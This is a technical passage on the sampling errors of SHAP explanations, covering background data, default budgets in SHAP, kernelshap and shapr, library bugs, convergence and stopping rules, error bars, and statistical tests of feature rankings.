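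A fixed or nearly fixed background can cause the same problem. Hwang and colleagues tested backgrounds of 100 representative points, made by K-means clustering of the training data. The explanations changed very little between runs, but they were often far from those based on the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top-three set differed from the full-data result in 89 per cent of comparisons when the background came from K-means, and in 6 per cent when it was 100 random rows. The differences came from the background alone, because every run covered all coalitions and so gave exact SHAP values for the value function defined by its background.

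Researchers can also change the background's composition deliberately. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes balancing the background for medical data, which changes the population a patient is compared with.

Someone can also choose the background rows to hide a model's behaviour. Laberge and colleagues consider an audit in which a company supplies the data rows and an outside auditor calculates SHAP values to measure how much a sensitive feature, such as gender, contributes to the difference in outcomes between two groups. In their experiments, a biased selection of background rows reduced that feature's attribution by up to 90 per cent, and statistical tests did not detect the bias. Rerunning SHAP on the supplied rows will reproduce the misleading result. To check it, the auditor would need to draw their own background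 rows from the full dataset.

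## Failures reported from software and applications

With default settings, KernelSHAP in the SHAP library gives nonzero values to at most ten features, however many the model uses. It evaluates every coalition when there are up to 11 features, but fewer than three coalitions per feature when there are 3,000. Users and developers have also reported impossible values, failed sum checks and random seeds that had no effect. These reports show that failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Absurd results are also overrepresented, because few people report a wrong explanation that looks plausible.

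### What the default budgets cover

The SHAP documentation gives KernelSHAP's default sample size as $2M + 2{,}048$ coalitions for $M$ features. Alibi, an explanation toolkit built on the SHAP library, has the same default according to Seldon's *KernelSHAP*. So does cuML, the RAPIDS library for machine learning on graphics processors.

The newer interface of SHAP's permutation explainer defaults to a fixed 500 evaluations per prediction, and each pair of forward and reverse passes uses $2M+1$ of them.

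| Features | Intermediate coalitions | KernelSHAP's default budget | Budget per feature | Permutation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,022 | 2,068 | covers all coalitions | 23 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 2,248 | 22 | 2 |
| 3,000 | about $10^{903}$ | 8,048 | 2.7 | none |

For 100 features, KernelSHAP by default samples about twice as many coalitions as Musco and Witter's benchmark, which used ten per feature. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of coalitions, the library's 12.7 per cent error on Communities would fall to between 8 and 9 per cent at the default setting, provided the user turns off the feature selection described below.

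The default budget is barely enough to fit the regression for 3,000 features. Each complementary pair adds only one equation, so the default provides $M + 1{,}024$ equations for $M-1$ free coefficients. The surplus is always 1,025 equations, which is plenty for 100 features but not for 3,000. Under a standard approximation for regressions with random inputs, the variance with 3,000 features is about four times what the large-sample formula predicts.

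The permutation explainer needs 6,001 evaluations for one pass over 3,000 features, so it stops with an error under the default limit of 500 evaluations. This is inconvenient, but safer than returning a poor estimate.

According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 corrected how the permutation explainer's older interface calculates its evaluation budget. Earlier versions may therefore have run more or fewer than the documented ten passes.

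The R package kernelshap adjusts the number of coalitions it evaluates for each prediction. According to RDocumentation's *kernelshap*, it computes exact values for up to eight features. With more features, it evaluates all the smallest and largest coalitions, then adds batches of $2M$ sampled ones, where $M$ is the number of features, until its estimated error is small enough or it reaches 100 batches. This allows up to 20,200 coalitions for 100 features, about nine times SHAP's default, and up to 606,000 for 3,000 features. The package also reports whether the estimated error became small enough for each explanation.

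Another R package, shapr, specialises in conditional SHAP values. *Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) proposes ways to make KernelSHAP's random coalition weights more stable, and shapr has a reweighting function for this. Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian institute that maintains the package, fixed two minor bugs in that function in a release after March 2025.

### Ten features at most

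The SHAP library can select a subset of the features before it fits the final regression, giving all the others a value of exactly zero. The `l1_reg` setting controls this selection. Its default is now `num_features(10)`, which keeps the first ten features that a penalised regression selects. The library then fits the final regression on those ten without the penalty, under the usual sum constraint.

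Suppose a linear model has 12 features that each contribute exactly 1. KernelSHAP without feature selection gives the correct values. By default, the library keeps only ten features, so two get 0 and the other ten get about 1.2 each. The total is still 12, but interchangeable features have different values, and a reader would conclude that two of them have no effect. A larger sampling budget does not help, since the limit of ten applies even when the library has evaluated every coalition.

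The old default, `auto`, used a statistical criterion (AIC) to select features if the budget covered less than 20 per cent of all coalitions, and otherwise kept them all. At the default budget, this selection starts at 14 features. Models with 11, 12 and 13 features therefore had no forced zeros under the old default, but have at least one, two and three respectively under the new one.

The change took years to arrive. According to the release notes for version 0.28.0, reproduced by NewReleases, `num_features(10)` would eventually replace `auto`, and a warning message in a Contextual AI tutorial gave version 0.29 as the release that would make the switch. According to the SHAP documentation, it happened in version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, but that version's release notes don't mention it. Someone who updated the library and reran an old analysis could easily have mistaken the new zeros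 for a change in the model or data.

Seldon's documentation still lists `auto` as Alibi's default, so two toolkits with the same sampling budget can return different explanations of the same prediction. Users can avoid this by turning feature selection off, which is reasonable if the budget is well above the number of features.

### When the regression has no unique solution

If the sampled coalitions don't determine all the coefficients, the SHAP library issues a warning and returns a least-squares solution anyway. Its suggested fixes are to use more samples, select fewer features or group features. The warning is easy to miss in a batch job that explains thousands of predictions.

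The solution it returns depends on the order of the columns. The library uses the sum constraint to eliminate the last selected feature, finds the smallest solution for the others, and gives the last feature whatever remains of the total. In the earlier example of $10z_1z_2 + 2z_3$ with only the coalitions {1} and {2, 3}, where any split of 7 between features 2 and 3 fits equally well, this procedure returns (5, 0, 7). If feature 2 were in the last column instead, it would get the 7 and feature 3 would get 0. The exact values are (5, 5, 2). (In practice the library would evaluate all six intermediate coalitions of such a small game, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

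A nearly singular regression can be worse, because the direct solver may return large values of opposite sign without a warning. Version 0.44.0 introduced a solver described in its release notes as faster and more stable, but no solver can recover information missing from the sample.

The ten-feature default makes these warnings rare, since the final regression has only nine free coefficients. The difficult step is choosing those ten from, say, 3,000 features. If the sample is too small to tell the features apart reliably, the library can choose the wrong ten and still solve the final regression.

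The R package kernelshap had similar problems early on. Its change log (ModelOriented, 2025) records that the matrix inversion could fail for some combinations of batch size and feature count. The first version used batches of $20\sqrt M$ coalitions, which is only 600 for a model with 900 features. In September 2022, version 0.2.0 raised the minimum batch size to $5M$, which dealt with the likely cause. It also replaced the inversion with a pseudo-inverse, which only removed the error message because a pseudo-inverse always returns an answer.

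### Impossible values and failed checks

A user of KNIME, a visual data analysis tool, got SHAP values below −1 and above 1 when explaining a gradient boosting model. The user's forum post, *SHAP values make no sense* by uie63112, mentions 100 rows to explain, 100 background rows and an "explanation set size" of 100. Another user asked for the workflow and the data, but nobody answered, and the thread was closed after 90 days.

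If the model output was a probability, the user was right to be suspicious, because every marginal contribution must then lie between −1 and 1. For log-odds and most regression targets, the values could be correct.

KernelSHAP can break this limit, but permutation sampling can't because it averages actual contributions. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present and 0 otherwise, and ignores feature 3. All three exact SHAP values are zero. If KernelSHAP samples only the coalitions {1} and {2}, both have the value 1, so the fit gives 1 to each of features 1 and 2. The three SHAP values must sum to 0, so feature 3 gets −2. These values fit the sample perfectly, but the largest in magnitude belongs to a feature the model never uses. A set size of 100 could cause similar errors in a model with many features if it refers to the number of coalitions, but that isn't clear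 from the thread.

Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* gives a better documented comparison, using both KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP to explain 500 predictions of a boosted-tree model on the Adult census data. With 1,000 coalitions, the largest difference between the two methods' SHAP values was 0.146 in log-odds, or nearly 4 percentage points for a prediction close to 50 per cent. Both methods gave the same ranking of features by average importance over the 500 predictions.

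Some of that difference may come from TreeSHAP, which was supposed to provide the exact values. Its totals differed from the correct ones by a constant 0.5 in 498 of the 500 cases, because the library had added the model's initial output to the baseline. In the other two cases the gaps were 0.58 and 0.84, more than the constant accounts for. KernelSHAP's totals are correct by construction, so the two methods' totals must differ by at least 0.34 for the prediction with the 0.84 gap. According to Alibi, several open issues in the SHAP library's repository concern this problem.

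The same page plots KernelSHAP's error against the number of coalitions sampled, but the code averages five runs before it calculates the error. If the runs are independent and have little bias, a single run's error is about 2.2 times what the plots show. A user who picks a number of coalitions from the curves would then need five times as many in a single run to get the accuracy shown.

The sum check is useful for TreeSHAP because nothing forces its values to add up. Users sometimes turn it off when it fails. In a GitHub issue about a test that used skorch, a library for PyTorch models, a developer disabled the check "for now" and warned that the SHAP values might then be inaccurate. Some failures are false alarms. According to its release notes, SHAP 0.47.1 fixed a tolerance that was too tight and an integer overflow in the check itself, but it also fixed incorrect SHAP values for tree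 models with missing data.

Other bugs produced errors too small for most users to notice. Until July 2025, the R package kernelshap calculated some coalition weights incorrectly. ModelOriented describes the differences as typically very small, and the bug did not affect models with interactions between at most two features. The package's two exact methods, KernelSHAP and permutation SHAP, should always give identical results, but before the fix they sometimes differed. Comparing two exact methods on a small model with three-way interactions is therefore a good test of new software.

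An update two months later fixed a bug that made the package ignore the user's random seed when it chose the background rows. Two runs with the same seed could therefore use different background rows and produce different SHAP values, even if both evaluated every coalition. In Python, SHAP did not log a message about reducing the background data to a smaller sample until version 0.52.0, in May 2026. The message has the level "info", which Python hides by default.

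### Images and medical records

Images have so many pixels that software usually groups them into segments and treats each segment as one feature. PnPXAI's *KernelShap*, an explainer for PyTorch models, does this and uses only 25 samples by default. A plain regression on 25 coalitions can determine at most 25 free coefficients, so it has no unique solution for an image with more than 26 segments, although the heat map would still look complete.

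Smaller segments give a more detailed explanation but make its SHAP values harder to estimate. DEEL's *Kernel Shap* warns that the quality of an explanation depends strongly on the grouping, and gives the example of a 299 × 299 image split into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, which makes about 22,500 features. SHAP's default formula would allow about 47,000 coalitions, or about two per feature. Larger groups reduce the sampling error, but the result can't show which part of a group mattered.

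Memory can also limit the sampling budget. In *SHAP*, Rob Geada, a developer at Red Hat, reported that a SHAP implementation there ran out of memory at sample sizes above about 5,000, whereas he found no real upper limit with the Python library. SHAP's default budget would exceed 5,000 samples with more than 1,476 features.

Medical records have many features when each measurement at each point in time counts as a separate one. In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) explained models that predict a patient's survival from a series of visits. On synthetic data with known attributions, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling had root-mean-square errors of 0.0064 and 0.0065 for one of the two models, only slightly better than random noise (0.0077). Their mean absolute errors were much lower than for noise (0.0019 and 0.0018, against 0.0061), so most values were fairly accurate and a few were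 far off.

Sampling is probably not the main cause of the errors, because the two estimators sample coalitions differently and their errors were almost identical. A conditional version that models how measurements depend on earlier ones halved the root-mean-square error. This suggests that the usual way of replacing absent features didn't match the definition behind the known attributions.

The method has a sampling weakness that would matter in data with many features. Its version of KernelSHAP includes each feature in a coalition with probability one half and corrects for this with weights. With 100 features, 99.8 per cent of coalitions contain between 35 and 65 features. Coalitions with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent have about a fifth of the total kernel weight, but a sample of realistic size will never include any. The correction therefore works only with an astronomical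 number of samples.

Anokhina and colleagues also removed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much the predictions changed. On records of 500 simulated patients with 98 features, removing KernelSHAP's top features changed one model's predictions by 0.0094 on average, compared with 0.0097 for a random ranking. They suggest sparse data as a reason for the noisy results. On a liver-disease dataset with 18 features, KernelSHAP did clearly better than the random ranking, with a change of 0.0262 compared with 0.0151. The test can't separate sampling error from other problems, but it provides no evidence that the ranking on the 98-feature dataset was informative.

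Genetic datasets can have even more features. If a researcher explains a model of 3,000 genes with SHAP's current defaults, each patient's explanation will contain at most ten genes, a limit that comes from the software and has no biological meaning.

### Language models and random outputs

In text, the features are usually words or tokens. Packt's *Trying SHAP for NLP* describes KernelSHAP as slow for text, where models can have hundreds or thousands of features. Language models that write text usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different responses, and the value of a coalition also becomes random.

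TokenSHAP, a method from 2024, treats the tokens of a prompt as players. It removes some of them, runs the model on the shortened prompt, and scores the response by its similarity to the full prompt's response. If the model samples its responses, a single score per shortened prompt is noisy.

Evaluating every coalition once does not remove this noise. If the score of each prompt has an independent random error with standard deviation $\tau$, the error in each exact Shapley value has variance

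$$\frac{2\tau^2}{d^2}\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}\frac{1}{\binom{d-1}{s}}.$$

For a prompt of ten words and $\tau = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the ten SHAP values add up to 0.5, they average 0.05, so the noise is about 40 per cent of a typical value. A program that stores and reuses each response repeats the same error each time it revisits a coalition.

The empty prompt, the full prompt, the ten prompts with one word and the ten with one word missing account for 91 per cent of the variance of this error. Generating ten responses instead of one for each of these 22 prompts would require 198 extra responses and more than halve the standard deviation.

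Similarity scores can also introduce a bias that repetition doesn't remove. The full prompt's response has a similarity of 1 to itself, but suppose two separate responses to that prompt have an average similarity of 0.8. Removing a word that has no effect then appears to lower the score from 1 to 0.8. In permutation sampling, the word added last gets this extra 0.2, so with ten words, each gets an extra 0.02 on average. The remedy is to score the full prompt with fresh responses too.

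A common shortcut also causes errors. It subtracts the average score of prompts without a word from the average score of prompts with it. If every subset of words is equally likely, this gives the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value. In the game $12z_1z_2z_3$, each feature would get 3 instead of 4. The values would sum to 9 rather than 12, so the error is detectable unless the software rescales them to the expected sum.

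When the software has access to the model's token probabilities, it can avoid random scores by fixing one response and calculating that response's probability after each shortened prompt. The explanation then applies only to that response, and a different response to the same prompt may depend on different words.

### Symptoms and checks

None of these symptoms proves a sampling error by itself, because each can also occur in a correct explanation.

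| Symptom | Likely cause in sampling | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for a feature the model ignores | Too few coalitions in KernelSHAP | Conditional SHAP gives credit to correlated features | Change only this feature and see whether the output ever changes |
| Unequal credit for interchangeable features | Too few orders, or selection of only one of them | The features have similar data, but the model uses them differently | Swap them in many coalitions and compare the outputs |
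| Reversed sign | Error larger than the true value | An interaction, or values for the other class | Confirm the class, then rerun with a larger budget |
| Large values that cancel | Nearly singular regression | Strong effects in opposite directions | Use a new seed and check the rank of the regression |
| Exact zero for a feature that matters | Feature selection, or an interaction the sample missed | The input has the same value as every background row | Turn selection off and increase the budget |
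| Probability contribution outside −1 to 1 | Too few coalitions in KernelSHAP | The values are in log-odds | Confirm the unit of the output |

Knowing which estimator was used narrows down the possible causes of a failure. If a model ignores a feature, adding it never changes the output, so permutation sampling gives it a value of exactly zero, even with a single order. A nonzero value must come from something else, such as random model outputs, a background that changes between evaluations or a conditional value function. For the same reason, permutation sampling can't give the wrong sign to the value of a feature that always pushes the output in one direction.

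KernelSHAP users can check for errors by adding a column of random numbers that the model never receives. The column's exact SHAP value is zero, so any other value is an error, and repeating the test with several such columns shows roughly how large the errors are. Feature selection must be turned off for this test, because the default keeps only ten features and will often set the extra columns to zero, and those zeros don't show whether the other features' values are accurate.

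A reversed sign can also come from an indexing mistake. For models with several outputs, SHAP used to return a list with one table of values per output. Since version 0.45.0, it returns a single array. Old code that selects the second element to get the values for the second class now gets the values for the second explained input. Rerunning with a new seed or more samples will not reveal the mistake.

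### Consequences for decisions

The cases above include wrong numbers, failed checks and confused users, but no one who is documented as having lost a loan or received the wrong treatment because of a sampling error. Possible harms therefore have to be inferred from how people use the values.

Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants specific reasons. If a lender takes these from the largest SHAP values that count against the applicant, the reasons could change from one run to another. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, two explanations of the same credit prediction often had different leading features. An applicant told that their savings are too low may spend a year building them up when existing debt was the main obstacle. The rejection would not change between runs, because the lender calculates SHAP values after the model has made its prediction.

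In a discrimination audit, the ten-feature default could hide a small but systematic effect. Imagine a model with 30 features in which sex lowers every woman's predicted chance of repayment by 1 percentage point, and ten other features always have larger effects. If the selection works as intended, sex gets a SHAP value of exactly zero for every applicant. Averaging over 10,000 applicants still gives zero, because each explanation has the same error. An auditor could conclude that the model doesn't use sex, although changing only this feature would show that it does.

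Researchers often check an explanation against what experts already know. Anokhina and colleagues, for example, report that their method highlighted albumin and bilirubin, two established markers of liver disease. Such agreement is some evidence that the ranking makes sense. But researchers are more likely to investigate a surprising result than a familiar one, so an error that moves a known marker to the top may go unnoticed. An error that hides an unknown marker is even harder to find, because nobody expects to see that marker.

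## Error bars, stopping rules and tests of feature rankings

A SHAP estimate can have an error bar even when the exact Shapley values are unknown, because the spread of the samples indicates roughly how far their average may be from the true value. Calculating the error bar usually takes no extra model evaluations. But the estimated error is also based on those samples, so if the first few happen to agree, it can be zero even when the explanation is badly wrong. Software that stops sampling once the estimated error is small will therefore sometimes stop while the explanation is still badly wrong.

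### Error bars for permutation sampling

If a feature's marginal contributions have a sample standard deviation of $s$ over $n$ sampled orders, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt n$. When $n$ is large, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors contains the exact Shapley value in about 95 per cent of runs.

Software that runs each order forwards and backwards should average a feature's two contributions and treat the result as a single draw, because the two passes are not independent. In the game $12z_1z_2z_3$, a feature's contribution has a standard deviation of 5.66 from one pass and 2.83 after averaging a pair. Treating the passes as independent would overstate the standard error by 41 per cent. In the parity game with 21 features, where both passes always give the same contributions, the same mistake would understate it by 29 per cent.

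With a standard deviation of 2.83 per pair, a standard error of 0.1 takes $(2.83/0.1)^2 = 800$ pairs. After the ten pairs that SHAP's older interface runs by default, the nominal 95 per cent interval contains the exact value of 4 in only 88 per cent of runs. When a feature gets 6 in nine or all ten pairs, the estimate is too high and the sample standard deviation is too low, so the interval is too narrow to include 4.

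These intervals apply to one feature at a time. To cover all 20 features of a model with 95 per cent confidence, the multiplier has to rise from 1.96 to about 3.02.

### Error bars for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP fits all its samples in one regression, so there is no list of separate contributions to take a standard deviation of. Covert and Lee suggest splitting the sample into independent batches of $m$ coalitions and fitting a separate regression to each. The scatter between the batch estimates shows the error at sample size $m$. Since the variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, the full sample of $n$ coalitions has

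$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_n) \approx \frac mn\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_m).$$

The bootstrap avoids small batches. It draws $n$ coalitions with replacement from those already evaluated, refits the regression, and repeats this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of the refitted values estimates the standard error. If the software samples complementary pairs, the bootstrap must draw whole pairs.

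A third method, based on Mayer and Wüthrich's limit theorem, needs only one fit. They suggest estimating the two matrices in the theorem's covariance formula, $J$ and $K$, from the sampled coalitions, using the fitted SHAP values in place of the exact ones.

For $12z_1z_2z_3$, the exact matrices satisfy $K = 40J$, and each feature's estimate has a variance of $80/n$. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 8,000 coalitions without pairing. With pairing, it takes 800 complementary pairs, or 1,600 coalition values.

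Mayer and Wüthrich found good agreement in their four-feature test when they used the exact matrices, which a user doesn't have. The estimated version is less reliable in small samples because the regression adapts to the sampled coalitions and leaves residuals that are too small. The earlier estimate (0, 0, 12) fitted both sampled coalitions exactly and left no residuals, so the formula would give every feature a standard error of zero. The usual correction multiplies the variance by $n/(n-d+1)$, which helps in larger samples but doesn't solve the problem when the fit is exact.

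In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) compared batches and the bootstrap with a formula from ordinary least squares. The bootstrap and the formula gave similar results. The batch method usually gave usable results but was occasionally far off, and they could not make it reliable.

They fitted a separate regression to each of 20 batches of 50 coalitions, and their real datasets had about 20 features on average. They blame the wide scatter of variance estimates and also warn that small batches can make the regression singular. With 20 well-behaved batches, the estimated standard error would typically be off by only 16 per cent, so the number of batches is probably not the main problem. A nearly singular batch can distort the estimate far more, because a single extreme value inflates the variance across all 20. Small batches also make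 the estimated error too large on average, by about 28 per cent for 20 features and batches of 50 under the standard approximation for regressions with random inputs.

Their least-squares formula has a different problem. It measures the noise in each coalition's value but leaves out the error from the choice of coalitions. They consider that error small because KernelSHAP has little bias, but a single run can be inaccurate even when bias is low. With a fixed background, the coalition values have no noise, so the formula would give a standard error of zero for any sample of coalitions. It probably matched the bootstrap in their tests because the main source of error there was noise in the coalition values, which were averaged over only ten random background draws.

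Goldwasser and Hooker needed these estimates for ControlSHAP, which reduces the error itself. ControlSHAP runs the same coalitions through a simple approximation of the model, whose Shapley values it can calculate exactly. If the sample overestimates a feature's Shapley value in the approximation, it probably does so in the model too, so the method subtracts a suitable fraction of the known error. The remaining variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. With the usual treatment of absent features, the typical reduction for leading features was up to 94 per cent for logistic regression. It was only 4 to 37 per cent for random forests, which a smooth approximation fits poorly.

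### A rule for when to stop

A standard error of 0.01 is small if the SHAP values range from −0.5 to 0.5 and useless if they range from −0.01 to 0.01. Covert and Lee therefore compare the largest standard error with the range of the estimates, and stop when

$$\max_i \hat\sigma_i < t\,\big(\max_i\hat\phi_i - \min_i\hat\phi_i\big),$$

with $t = 0.01$ as their example.

The same quantities can be used to forecast how many coalitions a run will need. Suppose that after 500 coalitions the largest standard error is 5 per cent of the range. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes 25 times as many coalitions, or 12,500. In Covert and Lee's tests, the forecasts were too high early in a run and became more accurate as it went on. This is probably because the rule uses the largest of many noisy standard errors, which tends to be an overestimate.

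The rule doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. If two features have independent errors and both standard errors are at the limit of $t = 0.01$, a gap between the features of less than about 2.8 per cent of the range is within the usual margin of error. With 30 features spread evenly over the range, neighbours would be only 3.4 per cent apart.

### Stopping too early, or never

The game $12z_1z_2z_3$ shows how the rule can fail in both directions. A pair of orders has three equally likely results, all of them wrong, so the first three pairs agree with probability 1/9. The estimated standard error is then zero and the range is 6, so the rule stops sampling and returns, say, (6, 0, 6). This is *false convergence*, in which the estimate passes the diagnostic but is wrong. Here feature 2 gets a value of 0 instead of 4.

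A standard error of zero is sometimes right. For $10z_1z_2 + 2z_3$, every pair of orders returns exactly (5, 5, 2), so stopping early would be correct. But three identical results aren't enough to distinguish the two games.

Requiring a minimum number of pairs makes this failure much less likely, since ten pairs all agree in only one run in 19,683. But the minimum helps little with interactions that appear in one order out of a thousand. Checking after every new sample adds to the risk, because the run ends the first time the estimated error happens to be low enough.

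If the first pairs disagree, the rule with $t = 0.01$ will practically never stop the sampling, even when every estimate is within 0.01 of the correct value. All three exact values are 4, so the range of the estimates is entirely error and shrinks as fast as the standard error. The largest standard error therefore stays at about half the range, however many pairs the software runs.

Exact ties among all features are rare in real models, but a prediction close to the baseline can have SHAP values that are all small and similar. An absolute tolerance solves this. The user sets the smallest error that would matter, in the units of the model's output, and the software stops when the largest standard error is below either this limit or the relative one.

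### Rules in other software

The R package kernelshap uses Covert and Lee's rule with a default tolerance of 0.005, and estimates standard errors from the variation between batches. When it reports that a prediction has not converged, the estimates may be poor, or they may be accurate but nearly equal across features.

The shapr package estimates standard errors with the bootstrap. For each explained prediction, it divides the largest standard error by the range of that prediction's SHAP values, then compares the median of these ratios with a tolerance. A run can therefore count as converged even if up to half the predictions miss the tolerance.

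*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality, with a tolerance such as 0.025, but underestimates the standard error. At each step, the method draws a new batch of coalitions and updates the previous estimate by solving a penalised regression. The stopping rule divides the variance of the estimates over all $n$ steps by $n$, which roughly gives the variance of their average. But the algorithm returns only the last estimate, whose variance doesn't fall as the number of steps grows, so after 100 steps the reported standard error is about a tenth of the real one.

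When the penalty is zero, for example, the formulas reduce each estimate to the KernelSHAP solution for the latest batch, and earlier batches have no influence. The algorithm already keeps a running average to calculate the variance. Returning this average would remove most of the discrepancy, but not the bias from the penalty, which the stopping rule can't detect.

In their tests on single predictions, the method took between 33 and 83 per cent less time than KernelSHAP to reach the same convergence threshold. But the same threshold doesn't mean equal accuracy if one method's standard errors are too small. On a dataset of Airbnb listings, the two methods' values had a correlation of 0.91, which leaves differences about 41 per cent as large as the spread of the values. Some of this may be KernelSHAP's own error.

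A second version of SIM-Shapley rejects a batch if it makes the updates much more variable than the estimates so far. This smooths the curves, but it also lowers the estimated error whether or not the estimate has become more accurate, because the calculation leaves out the batches that differ most.

### Why a flat curve proves little

Many users judge convergence by plotting the estimates against the number of samples and waiting for the curve to become flat. A running average always becomes flat, including when its error is still large. When draw $x_n$ arrives, the average $\bar x$ changes by

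$$\bar x_n - \bar x_{n-1} = \frac{x_n - \bar x_{n-1}}{n},$$

which is typically about $\sigma/n$. The error of the average is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, or $\sqrt n$ times as large. In $12z_1z_2z_3$, the 800th pair moves the estimate by about 0.0035, but the standard error is 0.1.

Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, studied neural networks that make predictions from relational databases, with up to 140 columns spread over several tables. For each column, they estimated a Shapley value for its effect on the predictions across a whole evaluation set. They recorded their permutation sampler's estimates every hour and stopped it when the change from one hour to the next levelled off.

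Hourly changes are larger than changes from single draws, but they also understate the error. If the sampler processes the same number of orders each hour, the typical change during hour $h$ is

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\sqrt{h-1}}.$$

In the tenth hour, the estimate moves by about a third of its standard error, so multiplying a typical change on the curve during that hour by 3 gives a rough error bar. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues could have calculated the standard error more simply. They rejected Hoeffding's bound because it would have required too many orders, but they tracked the averages with Welford's algorithm, which can also calculate the running variance. Dividing that variance by the number of orders and taking the square root gives the standard error.

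The choice matters because Levi-Yosefi and colleagues used the curves to explain why permutation sampling and KernelSHAP ranked the columns differently on several tasks. Since the curves of both methods were flat, they ruled out insufficient sampling and concluded that the difference came from how the two methods work. But both methods are supposed to estimate the same Shapley values, and they used the same replacement values for absent columns, so they would have agreed if both had converged.

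The disagreement may still be small in absolute terms. Before comparing rankings, the study grouped columns whose scores differed by no more than 1 per cent of the range. Grouping columns reliably this way would require standard errors well below 1 per cent of the range, and a flat curve can't show that they were that small. KernelSHAP used a fixed 3,000 coalitions, or about 21 per column for the largest database.

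Another possible cause is that the sampled coalitions were weighted twice. According to the paper, KernelSHAP drew coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel and then weighted them by the kernel again in the regression. If the code also does this, the estimates can settle on values other than the Shapley values, and no convergence curve would reveal the error.

Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for cases like this. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and finally measures each method's error against a run with a larger budget. A study should report that the methods disagree only if these checks fail to explain the difference. The database study left out the run with a larger budget.

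### Finding the top features

A lender who must give a rejected applicant four reasons needs to know which four of the model's 61 inputs have the highest SHAP values, but doesn't need accurate values for all 61. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) stops sampling as soon as the confidence intervals separate the top $k$ features from the rest.

At each step, the method splits the features into the $k$ with the highest estimates and the rest. It finds the lowest lower limit in the top group and the highest upper limit in the other group. Sampling ends when that upper limit exceeds the lower one by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the estimator can sample features separately, the next samples go only to the two features that set these limits, because the stopping rule depends only on them.

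Kariyappa and colleagues tested this on neural networks for four credit datasets. They looked for the top four features with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and a nominal failure probability of one in a million. The table compares their rule with one that stops only when every feature's interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$. The last column gives the number of coalitions needed for exact values. Each coalition takes one model evaluation because the study used a single baseline row.

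| Dataset | Features | Separate sampling: all intervals narrow | Separate sampling: top four separated | KernelSHAP: all intervals narrow | KernelSHAP: top four separated | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 397,607 | 27,982 | 221,114 | 27,632 | $2.3\times10^{18}$ |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 2,048 |
| HELOC | 23 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 59,230 | 12,986 | 8.4 million |
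| UCI Credit Approval | 15 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 32,768 |

The saving was largest on German Credit, where many features were clearly outside the top four. On Give Me Some Credit, even the best sampler needed more model evaluations than the exact calculation, so there was no reason to sample.

The tolerance prevents endless sampling when features are tied, but it means the method may include a feature whose SHAP value is up to 0.005 below the true fourth-highest value. The method also doesn't establish the order within the top four. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running it for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on if the order matters, but they did not test this.

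The failure probability of one in a million is optimistic because the intervals assume normally distributed estimates, an approximation that is least reliable for such rare events. They also account for the number of features but not for the number of times the method checks whether to stop.

### Testing the order of two features

To test whether one feature ranks above another, the software should calculate the difference between their contributions in each pair of orders, then find the standard error of the average difference. Combining the two features' separate standard errors can be misleading because their errors are often correlated. In $12z_1z_2z_3$, the three contributions have a fixed total, so overestimating one means underestimating at least one other. The difference between two features' contributions has a standard deviation of 4.9 per pair of orders, compared with 4.0 if their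 errors were independent.

Suppose a model has 30 features, and the third and fourth have exact SHAP values of 0.05 and 0.04. Suppose also that the difference between their contributions has a standard deviation of 0.08 per pair of feature orders. After ten pairs, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.025, two and a half times the true difference of 0.01, and the two features are ranked in the wrong order about 35 per cent of the time.

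For the gap of 0.01 to equal 1.96 standard errors, the software has to run

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.08}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 246$$

pairs. But the estimated gap will fall below its true value in half of all runs, so a test with this budget detects the difference only half the time. To detect it in 80 per cent of runs, we replace 1.96 by $1.96 + 0.84$, which gives about 502 pairs. Each pair takes 58 new coalition values, for a total of about 29,000. With 100 background rows, that is 2.9 million model evaluations for one prediction.

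This calculation assumes that the user chose the two features in advance. Normally, the estimates determine which features rank third and fourth, and any of the 27 features outside the top three could have ranked fourth. Allowing for all 81 comparisons between the top three and the rest raises the budget to roughly 1,160 pairs. If the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.01, each budget would be 100 times as large, and it would make more sense to report a tie.

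*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), by Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, provides tests for features chosen in this way. One procedure takes an existing set of estimates and tests the ranks from the top down, stopping at the first pair it can't separate. It might confirm the first two ranks, for example, with a limit on the probability that any of the confirmed ranks is wrong. The paper also gives algorithms that keep sampling until they have confirmed the top $k$ features, in order if required.

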